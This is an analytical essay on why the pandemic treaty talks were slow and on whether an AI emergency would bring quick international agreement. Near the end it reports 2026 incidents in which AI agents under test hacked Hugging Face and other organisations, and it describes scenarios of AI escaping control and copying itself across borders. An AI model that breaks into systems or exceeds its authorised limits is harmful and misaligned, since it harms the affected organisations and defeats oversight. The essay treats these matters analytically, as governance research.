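The most common explanation for the delay is that people stopped caring. Vaccines and past infections made COVID-19 less deadly, and WHO ended the emergency before governments had done most of their bargaining. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and rising prices took up leaders' time. By May 2025, most of the 26 leaders who had joined Tedros in calling for a treaty in March 2021 had left office, including those of Germany, Indonesia and Kenya.

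Welsh describes a related commitment problem, in which a government may sincerely promise something in a crisis but later find that keeping the promise no longer suits it. In 2021 a rich country that expected more deadly variants had some reason to want a fair system for sharing vaccines. By 2024 it had spare doses and a pharmaceutical industry to protect.

The other cases suggest that attention matters less once negotiations have begun. SARS was over within weeks of the working group's creation in 2003, but states still finished negotiating in two years. The tobacco and mercury treaties were agreed without any moment of alarm. The pandemic negotiators made many of their compromises shortly before deadlines, in the spring of 2024 and again in the spring of 2025, which suggests that a date set by the Assembly could replace some of the lost urgency. Fading attention better explains the weakness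 of the text, because few voters would now punish a government for refusing to pay or to share.

### Mpox during the talks

A new outbreak partly tested whether more alarm would have helped the negotiations. On 14 August 2024, ten weeks after the negotiators got their extension, Tedros declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease that causes painful sores and can kill. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had reported more than 15,600 cases and 537 deaths that year, and a new strain was spreading to neighbouring countries.

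The outbreak was a clear example of the dispute over vaccines. Rich countries had used a vaccine in the 2022 mpox outbreak, but the first donated doses reached Congo only on 5 September 2024. If a reminder of the danger could break the deadlock, negotiators had a good chance to finish in time for a special session of the Assembly that December.

Negotiators did not move faster after the mpox emergency declaration. They agreed on the text in April 2025, eight months after the declaration and a month before a deadline that had been set before it. The American withdrawal came between the declaration and the agreement, and may have done more to push negotiators to finish. There is no sign that mpox led any large group of countries to change its position on technology transfer or pathogen sharing.

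One reason may be that people can fit a shock into what they already believe, even when it adds urgency. African governments could cite the outbreak as proof that they needed guaranteed access to vaccines, and European governments as proof that the world needed better surveillance.

Mpox is an imperfect test because it caused few deaths outside Africa and never threatened to close schools or offices in Europe. The talks might also have gone even more slowly without it. Still, it is evidence against the idea that any official emergency will revive a stalled negotiation.

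### Who pays and who benefits

Conflict over costs and benefits best explains the cases. Welsh considers it the most important obstacle to cooperation on pandemics. Early warning is worth much more to a rich country that can act on it than to a country without the hospitals, tests or vaccines to respond. Rich countries can also largely protect themselves whatever poorer ones do, which reduces their incentive to pay. In climate change, by contrast, growing emissions in poorer countries can cancel out cuts in richer ones.

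The fast agreements avoided this conflict or settled it with money. The Chernobyl conventions required almost no spending. Some IAEA members without nuclear power feared that more safety work would take funds from technical aid, while others worried about the budget for weapons inspections. But Blix described the agency's annual safety budget rising only from $6 million to $8 million. The ozone talks involved real costs, which rich countries paid. The mercury convention also came with a promise of financial support for poorer members.

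Every major dispute in the pandemic talks, from surveillance to technology transfer, centred on how to share costs and benefits. The unfinished annex is almost entirely about this. The IHR amendments moved little money or technology between countries, which may be why they progressed faster.

Such conflicts don't always take years to settle. In 2020, EU leaders agreed on a recovery fund with much larger transfers, when most of the paying countries expected to gain from keeping the European economy intact. The Pandemic Agreement's negotiators, by contrast, were asking governments to spend money now to protect strangers in an emergency that might come decades later.

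### Disputed origins and blame

How COVID-19 began is still uncertain. Most virologists think the virus passed from animals to people, probably at or near a market in Wuhan. Others suspect an accident at one of the city's laboratories that studied coronaviruses. In June 2025, WHO's expert group on the origins of new pathogens concluded that the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information the group requested.

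The dispute over the virus's origins hurt international cooperation in 2020. Australia called for an independent inquiry that April, and China imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley the next month, officially over unfair pricing. Arguments over blame also delayed the ceasefire resolution. Wilkinson and colleagues emphasize the contested origins in explaining why governments failed to cooperate. They argue that a crisis is less likely to lead to good governance when countries can blame particular actors instead of facing a shared weakness.

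But the Soviet Union was clearly responsible for Chernobyl. Western governments blamed it loudly, and the two sides still adopted two conventions within five months. Other countries also knew that the financial crisis began in the American mortgage market. WannaCry doesn't fit the theory well either, because governments publicly blamed hackers linked to North Korea and still agreed on no treaty. Clear responsibility is not enough to produce an agreement, but it doesn't seem to hinder one much.

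The facts about Chernobyl, unlike those about COVID-19, were soon settled. Soviet experts presented a detailed account of the accident at an IAEA meeting in August 1986, which muted the criticism. China made no comparable disclosure. The nuclear conventions also covered future accidents, not compensation for Chernobyl, so the Soviet Union could sign them without accepting liability.

Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement could likewise write rules for the next outbreak without deciding how the last one began. On 30 March 2021, Britain, Norway and South Korea supported both the leaders' call for a treaty and a statement by 14 governments criticising the limits of the first WHO-led study of the virus's origins. Negotiators later missed their May 2024 deadline because of disputes over prevention, technology and vaccines. Arguments over origins probably delayed the start of the talks and made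 intrusive investigations harder to agree on, but they do little to explain the years of bargaining.

States also have a lasting reason to keep blame out of health treaties. Welsh observes that any country could be the source of the next pandemic. The 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, for example, was first detected in the United States. Few governments want to create a liability that might fall on them.

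### Distrust of WHO and appeals to sovereignty

Many people trusted WHO less after the pandemic. Some thought it had been too slow or too polite to China, and others resented lockdowns and vaccine mandates, although national governments had imposed these. Welsh writes that populist politicians treated both international officials and scientific experts as a self-serving elite. A government that gains support by defying WHO may even welcome its criticism.

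Wilkinson and colleagues add that WHO was already weak and could not enforce anything. The IAEA had the same limitation in 1986. It could not regulate reactors, its members kept its budget tight, and it could do only what they approved. It still succeeded because states asked it to host talks and draft texts, which WHO could also do in 2021.

Appeals to sovereignty were also common in the nuclear talks, where they helped block mandatory safety standards. They narrowed the conventions more than they slowed them. Similarly, in the talks on the IHR and the Pandemic Agreement, negotiators gave up enforcement and added reassurances about national powers. These concessions took time, but they were easier to make than promises of money.

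Distrust may do more harm after adoption. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements to see why some states sign but never ratify. Neither the number of verification measures nor provisions on compliance and disputes made a statistically significant difference. Based on earlier literature and individual cases, the researchers suspect that domestic politics is the reason, though their data can't confirm it. They also point out that the longer a treaty waits, the more likely a new government with different views will take office. If they are right, the Pandemic Agreement's concessions on sovereignty may bring few extra ratifications, and the delay over the annex could lead some states not to ratify.

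### Breadth and consensus

The notification convention has one main duty, to tell other countries about an accident. The Pandemic Agreement covers health systems, animal diseases, research, manufacturing, trade, finance and more. Welsh finds that treaties with detailed follow-up protocols work best on specific problems with proven solutions, such as ozone depletion, and much less well on problems with many parts. Breadth probably explains much of why the Pandemic Agreement took 64 months, compared with five for the notification convention after Chernobyl.

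The pandemic treaty's breadth doesn't fully explain why it took so long, since the tobacco convention covers subjects from advertising to taxes and smuggling and took about four years. The breadth also came partly from the conflict over costs and benefits, because neither richer nor poorer countries would have signed a short treaty containing only what the other side wanted.

Negotiators also tried to reach consensus, which gave any determined minority a chance to hold out. WHO's Constitution allows adoption by a two-thirds vote, so they could have adopted a text earlier. But a treaty on vaccines is of little use without the countries that make them, and no vote can force a government to ratify. IAEA members in 1986 and the tobacco negotiators also worked by consensus. Since nearly all the cases had this requirement, it can't explain why some were slow, though it helps explain why the results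 were weak. Blix called the notification convention the "common denominator that was achievable".

### Two lists of conditions

Researchers on AI governance have used cases like these to predict when a crisis will lead to agreement. One list of five conditions comes from a comparison of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, ozone and the recent pandemics, made to judge whether warning shots tend to produce treaties. Warning shots are events that reveal an extreme future risk without being the final catastrophe. Writing for Chatham House in March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues drew a similar list from the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19. The table compares the two lists and gives a case that fits each condition badly.

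| Condition | List of five | Wilkinson and colleagues | Awkward case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An institution that can convene states | Yes | Yes | WHO existed in 2020, with binding regulations and a treaty procedure |
| A clear cause or a clearly framed problem | Yes | Yes | States adopted the Montreal Protocol before scientists had explained the ozone hole |
| Harm that crosses borders | Yes | Yes, and it should hit all major powers equally | Chernobyl's fallout did far more harm in Europe than in the United States |
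| Governments with compatible interests | Yes | Yes | Hard to judge before the talks succeed or fail |
| A solution that is ready to use | Yes | A recommendation, to draft treaties in advance | The IHR revision of 2005 still took two years after long preparation |
| Experts and officials whose authority people accept | Partly, as a feature of the institution | Yes | The Soviet Union had ignored the IAEA's guidelines |

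Each list includes institutions, a clear problem, shared harm and compatible interests as factors that help. This is plausible and fits Kingdon's view that problems, solutions and politics have to come together. The lists differ mainly on solutions, which Wilkinson and colleagues treat as something governments should prepare rather than as a feature of promising crises. Wilkinson and colleagues also draw two lessons that are hard to combine. They conclude from the banks that crises affecting all major powers offer the best prospects for comprehensive governance, and from WannaCry that narrow technical crises may be easier to coordinate.

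Neither list is a tested theory. Five conditions, each met or not, can combine in 32 ways, but each list is based on only a handful of cases. Choosing famous or varied cases can also leave out crises that met the conditions and still led to nothing. The researchers also already knew how each crisis had ended when they decided which conditions it had met. This makes it easy to judge WHO too weak because the response failed, and the IAEA strong because it succeeded. The problem is worst for compatible interests, since the best evidence that governments had them is usually that they reached an agreement.

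A better test would start with every crisis of a given kind, famous or not. One such list is WHO's eight emergency declarations between 2009 and 2024, which covered H1N1 influenza, polio, Zika and COVID-19 once each, and Ebola and mpox twice each. Only COVID-19 led states to open negotiations on a new treaty. Most of the other emergencies were far smaller, so one in eight is not the chance that a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 will lead to treaty negotiations. But the figure is a useful correction to lists made up of crises that nearly all are remembered for what followed.

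## Whether COVID-19 predicts the response to an AI emergency

COVID-19 gives reason to doubt that an AI emergency would bring quick international agreement. An AI emergency here means a sudden, widely visible harm or loss of control that AI systems cause and that calls for a response from several governments. Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about how closely such an event would resemble the pandemic, and therefore about how much the pandemic should lower expectations of quick agreement.

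### The hope

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the think tank Chatham House, give the fullest statement of the hope. They begin with reasons why ordinary diplomacy on AI has stalled:

- The United States has no incentive to limit its AI industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.
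- International bodies have little technical capacity and cannot enforce rules on powerful states.
- Companies know far more about their systems than regulators do, and have much more money.
- Governments increasingly disagree about basic facts, including what counts as credible evidence of danger.

A crisis could change this by making inaction worse than coordination. The paper's examples include AI failures that spread across financial markets, autonomous weapons that provoke a deadly response, and a model that turns out to be under less human control than people assumed. The paper calls relying on such a crisis "explicitly second-best" and warns that the response to AI may resemble the response to climate change, where mounting harm has led to commitments that are too weak.

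Wilkinson and colleagues make a more careful claim than the popular one. They think a crisis could open the way to binding rules if governments have prepared drafts and institutions. One disappointing crisis cannot refute that claim, but it can show how hard the condition is to meet.

### The argument from COVID-19

The argument against the hope has three premises:

1. COVID-19 was a clear and severe shock.
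2. Quick binding agreement did not follow.
3. An AI emergency would resemble COVID-19 in the ways that matter.

If all three are true, an AI emergency probably won't produce quick binding agreement either.

Nobody disputes that COVID-19 was a severe shock. It is less certain that it was a clear one, because everyone could see the disease but governments never agreed on where it came from. If Wilkinson and colleagues are right to blame much of the failure on that dispute, COVID-19 is better evidence about crises whose cause is disputed than about those whose cause is obvious.

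The premise about agreement holds globally but not for the European Union. The amended IHR took 68 months to become binding, and no government can sign the Pandemic Agreement yet. EU leaders agreed on a recovery fund within six months and had its legal basis in force within seventeen. So the premise is strongest for agreements among many countries that share few institutions.

Most of the debate is about the third premise.

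### Krakovna and Shah on learning from smaller disasters

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, made an early version of the argument in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). "Slow takeoff" means that AI transforms the economy over several years instead of suddenly. Many people find this reassuring because society would have time to learn from weaker systems, notice warning signs and agree that there is a problem.

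Krakovna replied that governments had all three advantages with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. They had dealt with SARS, but did not adapt what they had learned to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, but most failed to stock up on protective equipment. People were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu" in March 2020. She concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved.

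Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised three objections in the discussion that followed:

- The pandemic brought many new problems at once, whereas the basic reasons why AI systems pursue the wrong goals should stay much the same as the systems grow more powerful.
- Institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19. That was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI if there were years to decide.
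- People cannot stop new diseases from arising, so they have to limit the damage. With AI they can learn from failures in weak systems and avoid building dangerous ones.

Shah withdrew much of the first objection after another participant pointed out that governments had also failed at familiar tasks, such as testing. He recognised a weakness in the second himself, since without a crisis there may be nothing to make institutions act quickly. The third is the strongest because, if prevention is what matters, the relevant evidence is what governments did about pandemics before 2020. They did little then, despite years of expert warnings, so the objection makes the precedent look worse.

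Krakovna and Shah were discussing how well institutions respond in general, not how fast states agree on treaties. A government can handle an outbreak badly at home and still negotiate well, or the reverse. A later commenter on Krakovna's post, apparently Krakovna herself, was slightly more hopeful, noting that governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, which suggests that smaller AI disasters could give institutions useful practice. The commenter also observed that there had been no significant new effort to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens deadlier or easier to spread.

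### Soares and the test of dangerous virus research

The next round of the debate centred on gain-of-function research. Nate Soares (So8res) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used it in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 page on the website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out the argument in full.

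The argument is that governments did not ban the riskiest pathogen experiments after COVID-19, so they will probably also fail to restrict advanced AI, which should be much harder because AI is far more profitable. Few scientists do these experiments and, according to the page, the benefits so far have been negligible, so a ban would sacrifice little. Many experts think that a laboratory accident might have started the pandemic, and on this view even a small chance that such work had killed millions should have been reason enough for a ban. By August 2025 the research still continued "largely unfettered" around the world.

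Later events have slightly weakened this argument. In May 2025, more than five years after the emergency declaration, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. In *Caring, the problem within*, the virologist Wain-Hobson calls this an unexpected breakthrough after 13 years, but adds that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not followed. The website also acknowledges the pause. The pandemic still has not led to any international restriction on such research.

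The test may also have been harder than it looks, because governments were reacting to a cause that most virologists consider unlikely. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that the debate became more bitter after the pandemic began. In 2014, by contrast, the United States paused funding for some of these experiments within months of several accidents at federal laboratories. Those accidents killed nobody, but there was no doubt about what had happened, and they led to a restriction sooner than the pandemic did, although only in one country and only until 2017.

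### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, replied to Soares's post with what he considered the only viable counterargument. He argued that governments are large and inconsistent, so they can do well on a hard problem after failing at an easier one. He called the COVID-19 experience "just one example" and suggested there might be a 10 per cent chance of sensible government action on AI. He also asked for research into the best historical examples, judged by how much they resembled the AI problem and how well governments had responded.

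Other commenters suggested the bans on chemical weapons and on gases that damage the ozone layer. One recalled that Anders Sandberg, a researcher on global risks, had looked into this and concluded that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons had little use against a modern army, and industry found substitutes for the gases.

Nuclear weapons are a better example for Kokotajlo, because many governments had strong reasons to want them but few have acquired them. This shows that success at a hard task can accompany failure at an easier one. It is weaker evidence for the prospect of an AI agreement, because the United States and the Soviet Union mostly restrained other countries and kept their own weapons. Scholars who reviewed the history in 2024 found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology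 that lacked a ready substitute.

Kokotajlo is right that Soares concluded too much from one case. But optimists still need to find a case in which leading powers gave up something they valued, and the candidates so far are weak.

### Governments or companies

Some of the disagreement arises because people have different actors in mind when they discuss what a warning shot would change. Wilkinson and colleagues mean governments and binding rules. In replies to Soares, Shah and Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, said they had mainly been thinking of AI companies. Hubinger hoped that a scare would affect companies already worried about risk, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Shah expected it to bring more safety research and make it easier to persuade companies to adopt particular safety techniques.

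COVID-19 is poor evidence about this second hope. Vaccine makers moved extremely fast in 2020, but they were developing a product they could sell. A company that delays an AI system after a scare gives up revenue and may fall behind competitors, though it can do so within days and without anyone's consent. The AI incidents of 2026 are more direct evidence of whether companies choose to delay.

Two participants gave rough estimates. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot at under 10 per cent. If one came, he gave an 80 per cent chance that it would make AI developers shift resources to safety, and a 70 per cent chance that this shift would then be enough to prevent disaster. Eli Lifland put the chance of at least one warning shot at 75 per cent. He multiplied this by a 50 per cent chance that people working on AI safety would have a good plan, a 35 per cent chance that they would have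 the influence to carry it out, and a 5 per cent chance that the plan would make the difference, which gives about 0.7 per cent. Both said they wrote quickly, and their estimates are mainly useful for showing that Larsen doubted a warning would come at all, while Lifland doubted the response would be enough.

### Why a warning might fail to warn

Later writing pays more attention to what the emergency would look like. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that people would not get a second chance against an AI capable of destroying humanity, so any warning has to come from a weaker system. People could draw the wrong lesson from that warning. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies could blame bad users and say the world needed better AI for defence.

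Researchers who favour halting work on superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human, have since tried to test particular scenarios. They ask questions such as whether an event would be sudden and surprising, whether people would attribute it to AI, and whether it would turn them against further AI development. The table lists the main difficulties they find.

| Event | Main difficulty |
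| --- | --- |
| A pandemic that someone created with AI's help | Investigators may never show that AI was involved, and governments may want more AI to fight the disease |
| An AI-run attack on power or water supplies | People have long expected such attacks and may demand AI-based defences |
| Armed robots used against crowds | The public may blame the police or the manufacturer, or may have grown used to such machines gradually |
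| A sudden military advantage from AI | Other governments may want the same technology |

The researchers chose the scenarios themselves and left out some important ones, including an AI system that escapes and acts on its own. But the last row shows a possibility with no close equivalent in the pandemic. An AI disaster could make people want the technology by proving how powerful it is, whereas COVID-19 did not make anyone want the virus.

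Two shorter pieces are also pessimistic. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* treats the pandemic as a typical crisis and predicts a middling response, in which AI becomes a partisan issue and is not banned. A reader objected that a middling response could still end in extinction. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* raises the concern that people can no longer hear a warning because their sources of information have deteriorated. Wilkinson and colleagues share that concern, and recommend that allied governments investigate an AI crisis jointly and agree on its cause before competing stories take hold.

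People who are already prepared can also use a disaster that is only weakly connected to their goal. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of the invasion of Iraq. Some American officials had wanted to invade before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. Politicians who already wanted to stop the development of superintelligence could similarly use a minor AI accident. Soares and Yudkowsky therefore agree with Wilkinson and colleagues that preparation matters, but are much more reluctant to wait for a crisis.

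### Fewer parties

A pandemic treaty has to include almost every country, because an outbreak can start anywhere. An AI agreement could begin with just the United States and China, where nearly all frontier AI companies are based. Fewer governments could then block it, and it would avoid much of the quarrel between rich and poor countries that has held up the Pandemic Agreement.

But the two remaining governments, the United States and China, are difficult partners. In 2020 they delayed a Security Council resolution on a global ceasefire for months, although it required almost nothing of them. They did both accept the G20's suspension of debt payments, whose text avoided questions of blame. An AI agreement might avoid blame too, but each side would have to verify the other's compliance, and China's refusal to let outsiders examine its models would be an obstacle.

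Other countries would still have some influence. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that middle powers can host talks and that some control essential parts of the supply chain. But a deal between two powers could repeat a fault of the post-2008 banking reforms, which gave poorer countries little say in rules that affected them.

### The price of restraint

During the pandemic, governments argued mostly about vaccines, money and manufacturing know-how, all of which they wanted. They also want AI, so vaccines are a closer parallel to it than the virus is, and the fact that nobody wanted the virus is a weak reason to expect agreement on AI to be harder. Rich governments gave billions of dollars to COVAX but kept their priority access to vaccines.

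States would give up more under a treaty restricting the training of powerful AI than by sharing early vaccine doses. Those doses were most valuable for about a year, whereas a lead in AI might bring lasting economic and military advantages, so COVID-19 probably makes such a treaty look more likely than it is. The pandemic is a better guide to narrow agreements. For example, states would give up little by agreeing to report serious AI accidents, just as they gave up little in the nuclear convention they adopted five months after Chernobyl.

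An AI emergency might encourage more cooperation than COVID-19 did, because countries may be less able to protect themselves alone. Rich countries could largely protect themselves from COVID-19 with vaccines, which weakened their interest in a fair system. If an AI system were out of control and could copy itself across borders, a government might have no equivalent protection. That would give the United States and China a stronger common interest than they had in 2020, unless each decided that the best defence was a more powerful AI of its own.

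### Finding the cause, and time to respond

WHO's experts could not settle the origin of COVID-19, partly because China withheld information. After an AI failure, the evidence of what happened would often be in a company's records. With access to them, investigators might learn more about the cause in a week than virologists have learned about the origin of COVID-19 in years. But the company might not have kept the records, or might prefer to hide that its AI was misused. An attacker could also divide the work among several AI services or use a freely available model that nobody monitors.

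States sometimes agree before the science is settled, as they did on the ozone layer. They are less likely to do so if nobody can show that AI was involved, because they would not know they were dealing with an AI emergency.

Speed is probably the most important difference between COVID-19 and an AI emergency. COVID-19 killed people over several years, and a treaty that comes too late for one pandemic can still help in the next. An agreement to prevent loss of control over AI is of little use once control is lost, so governments would have to finish it before a deadline that nobody knows. A less dangerous emergency might be over in days, like the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, leaving plenty of time for talks but little pressure to finish them.

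### Guest's estimate

In 2023, Oliver Guest, an AI governance researcher, tried to estimate how likely the United States and China would be to agree on a treaty, probably joined by American allies, and how long it would take. The treaty he imagined would ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI systems with harmful goals. Inspectors and monitoring devices in computer chips would check compliance, and members would stop exporting advanced chips to non-members.

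Guest starts from a "risk awareness moment", after which concern about extreme risks is high enough to make drastic measures possible, though not inevitable. A disaster, an influential speech or a gradual change of opinion could cause one. His main estimate assumes that both political elites and the public in the United States and China have had such moments. It also assumes that at least ten experienced people are working mainly on the agreement and are willing to risk some of their credibility for it.

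Under those conditions, he gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States and some allies would agree informally on what they wanted. If they did, he gave a 70 per cent chance of serious talks with China. Multiplying the two gives 42 per cent, which he rounded to 40. He counted talks as serious if they would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe or a point of no return came first. So the 40 per cent is close to a forecast of agreement, given enough time.

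For the time to signature, he averaged five groups of past agreements:

| Group | Weight | Average years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on the main categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements of richer countries with the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
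| Those proposed by a great power and related to security | 30% | 3.2 |
| Weighted average | | 4.5 |

He then reduced the average to about four years, with a 90 per cent interval of two to eight. He thought frightened leaders would hurry, though AI is somewhat harder to verify than many weapons, and governments might go slowly while they learned which measures worked.

On these figures, a fast agreement is very unlikely. If the median is four years and there is a 5 per cent chance of finishing in under two years, the chance of a signed agreement is about 20 per cent (half of 40) within four years of the alarm and about 2 per cent within two. This is only an illustration, because Guest did not combine his numbers this way. The estimates apply only if the alarm has been raised in both countries and the campaign for a treaty exists.

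COVID-19 fits the slow half of Guest's range. The Pandemic Agreement took more than five years to reach adoption and is still not open for signature. Guest also assumed that only months would pass between the alarm and formal talks. States took 22 months to agree on a mandate for talks after COVID-19, but only one month after Chernobyl. An AI agreement with far fewer parties could well be reached faster than the pandemic treaty.

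The estimate has several weaknesses:

- All the past agreements succeeded, so they say nothing about how often proposals fail. Guest looked for data on that and found none, which means the 60 and 70 per cent are his own judgement.
- The groups overlap and measure time from different starting points, some from formal talks and others from the first written proposal.
- The safeguards agreements have a large effect on the result. Without them the weighted average falls from 4.5 years to 3.3.

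A follow-up report later in 2023 estimated at least a 40 per cent chance that there would be time to put such a treaty into effect while it was still useful. The report used Guest's four-year figure, so it does not independently confirm his work.

### How far one failed case should move a forecast

Kokotajlo points out that COVID-19 is one example, and some invented numbers can make this point more exact. Suppose someone believed before 2020 that a severe global crisis had a 50 per cent chance of producing a binding worldwide agreement, in force within two years. COVID-19 did not produce such an agreement.

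The more evidence the earlier forecast rested on, the less COVID-19 should change it. Let *n* be the number of past crises that would justify the confidence placed in that forecast, and let *w* be the weight of COVID-19 as a guide to AI, from 0 for irrelevant to 1 for a perfect match. Half of the *n* earlier cases count as successes, and COVID-19 adds a failure with weight *w*, so the new forecast is 0.5*n* / (*n* + *w*).

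| Earlier evidence | New forecast if COVID-19 counts fully | If it counts as half a case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worth 2 crises | 33% | 40% |
| Worth 5 crises | 42% | 45% |
| Worth 10 crises | 45% | 48% |

One failure should change a forecast based on ten good precedents by only a few percentage points. Few people have that many precedents, though, and someone relying mainly on Chernobyl and one other case should change their forecast much more. Someone who was certain that a bad enough crisis would force quick agreement should give up that belief. Krakovna wrote in 2020 that the response to COVID-19 had mildly surprised her and had changed her assessment of AI risk only slightly.

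COVID-19 should not lower Guest's 40 per cent in the same way, because that figure is for whether serious talks begin, and the pandemic did lead to talks and an adopted text. It mainly counts against his assumption that talks would begin within months.

Counting cases also leaves out the reasons for their outcomes. If the pandemic talks were slow mainly because rich and poor countries disagreed over vaccines, the failure is less relevant to a deal between two rival powers. If they were slow because governments rarely give up an advantage for a future benefit, the failure is more relevant than an ordinary case.

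### Ready-made treaty drafts

Wilkinson and colleagues mainly propose writing agreements before a crisis. Each draft would have a fixed core that sets out its purpose and main obligations, and separate modules that governments could combine to suit the event. It would use existing means of enforcement where possible. Governments would also agree in advance on "red lines", such as the use of AI to design biological weapons, and crossing one would trigger a set procedure.

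Some drafting has begun outside government. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, has proposed a *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* to address catastrophic misuse, loss of human control, and whether to develop systems that vastly surpass human abilities. The proposal is at a much earlier stage than the American-led draft behind the Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, Wilkinson and colleagues' main precedent.

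COVID-19 is a hard test for this proposal because, by 2020, WHO already had a procedure for adopting treaties and had binding regulations on emergencies. Its 2011 influenza framework also offered a model for the most disputed bargain, yet negotiators still have not agreed on the annex that covers it.

Defenders of ready-made drafts can point out that WHO had institutions but no draft treaty. If a ready draft had saved all 14 months between the mandate and the first full draft, states would have adopted the agreement after 50 months instead of 64, which is a useful gain. A draft might also have shortened the 22 months before the mandate. But states spent most of the remaining time disputing who would pay and who would benefit, which a draft cannot settle.

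Wilkinson and colleagues suggest leaving difficult questions about enforcement, sharing costs and limits on sovereignty until governments approve the text and bring it into force. This would make drafting possible now, when they think binding coordination is close to impossible. But WHO's members did roughly the same when they postponed the annex, and the whole agreement is now held up by it. A crisis might make those questions easier to settle, as COVID-19 did for the EU's recovery fund, but it might also make governments more protective of what they have, as the vaccine shortage did in 2021.

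The proposal is more convincing for measures that need little new consent. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest, for example, that the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. The dollar swap lines of March 2020 worked this way, because central banks already had the contracts and the authority to use them.

The treaties best suited to drafting in advance are those under which governments would give up little, or have already settled what they would give up. The United States and China could work out the wording of a duty to warn other governments about a dangerous AI accident now, and they would give up little by accepting it. A limit on AI training would not be ready for drafting until they had decided what each was willing to give up.

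## The AI incidents of 2026 and what governments agreed afterwards

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Ten weeks earlier, the public had learned that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into a company's systems. That summer's incidents and the responses to them are a first, small test of whether an AI emergency would bring agreement.

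### What happened

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, in incidents going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. An OpenAI agent also opened non-public files on an Australian government data portal, one of the hacks that OpenAI had acknowledged by mid-November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

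The table lists the main responses and counts the days from 16 July.

| Date in 2026 | Days | Response | Level | Legal status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 August | 33 | OpenAI announces a pause in some training | Company | Voluntary |
| 31 August | 46 | Anthropic announces pauses in some testing and training | Company | Voluntary |
| 23 September | 69 | AI executives brief the UN Security Council | International | Creates no obligations |
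| 25 September | 71 | The United States and China announce a dialogue and an incident channel | International | Political commitment, not binding |
| 29 September | 75 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Domestic | Voluntary |
| 19 November | 126 | Trump and Xi agree on human involvement in military uses of AI | International | Unwritten and not binding |

### Pauses and calls to slow down

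The companies acted before governments did. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused one stage of its latest models' training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI paused more work on its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI then shelved the October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

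This gives some support to Hubinger and Shah, who expected a scare to affect AI companies more than governments. No law required these delays, which probably cost the companies money, but each company chose what to pause and when to resume. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on 3 September, just over two weeks after it announced the first pause.

The heads of both companies also called for slower AI development (ABC News, *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday*, 2026). On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for outside evaluators to work within the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between governments. Companies have a commercial reason to prefer a joint slowdown to slowing alone.

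### The Security Council briefing

Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Hugging Face's chief executive Clément Delangue briefed the Security Council on 23 September. Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Delangue used the attack on his company to argue for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

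The governments on the Council disagreed about what to do. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the United States opposed a global regulator and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. China called for emergency response mechanisms and stronger regulation, and France called for an international framework. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

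AI was on the Council's agenda before the incidents. The Council held its first meeting on the risks of AI in 2023, and the American secretary of state chaired another in 2024, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The attack probably explains why Delangue was at the briefing, and it gave the speakers a recent example. But the briefing created no duties, and governments took positions close to those they had held before.

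### The US–China dialogue

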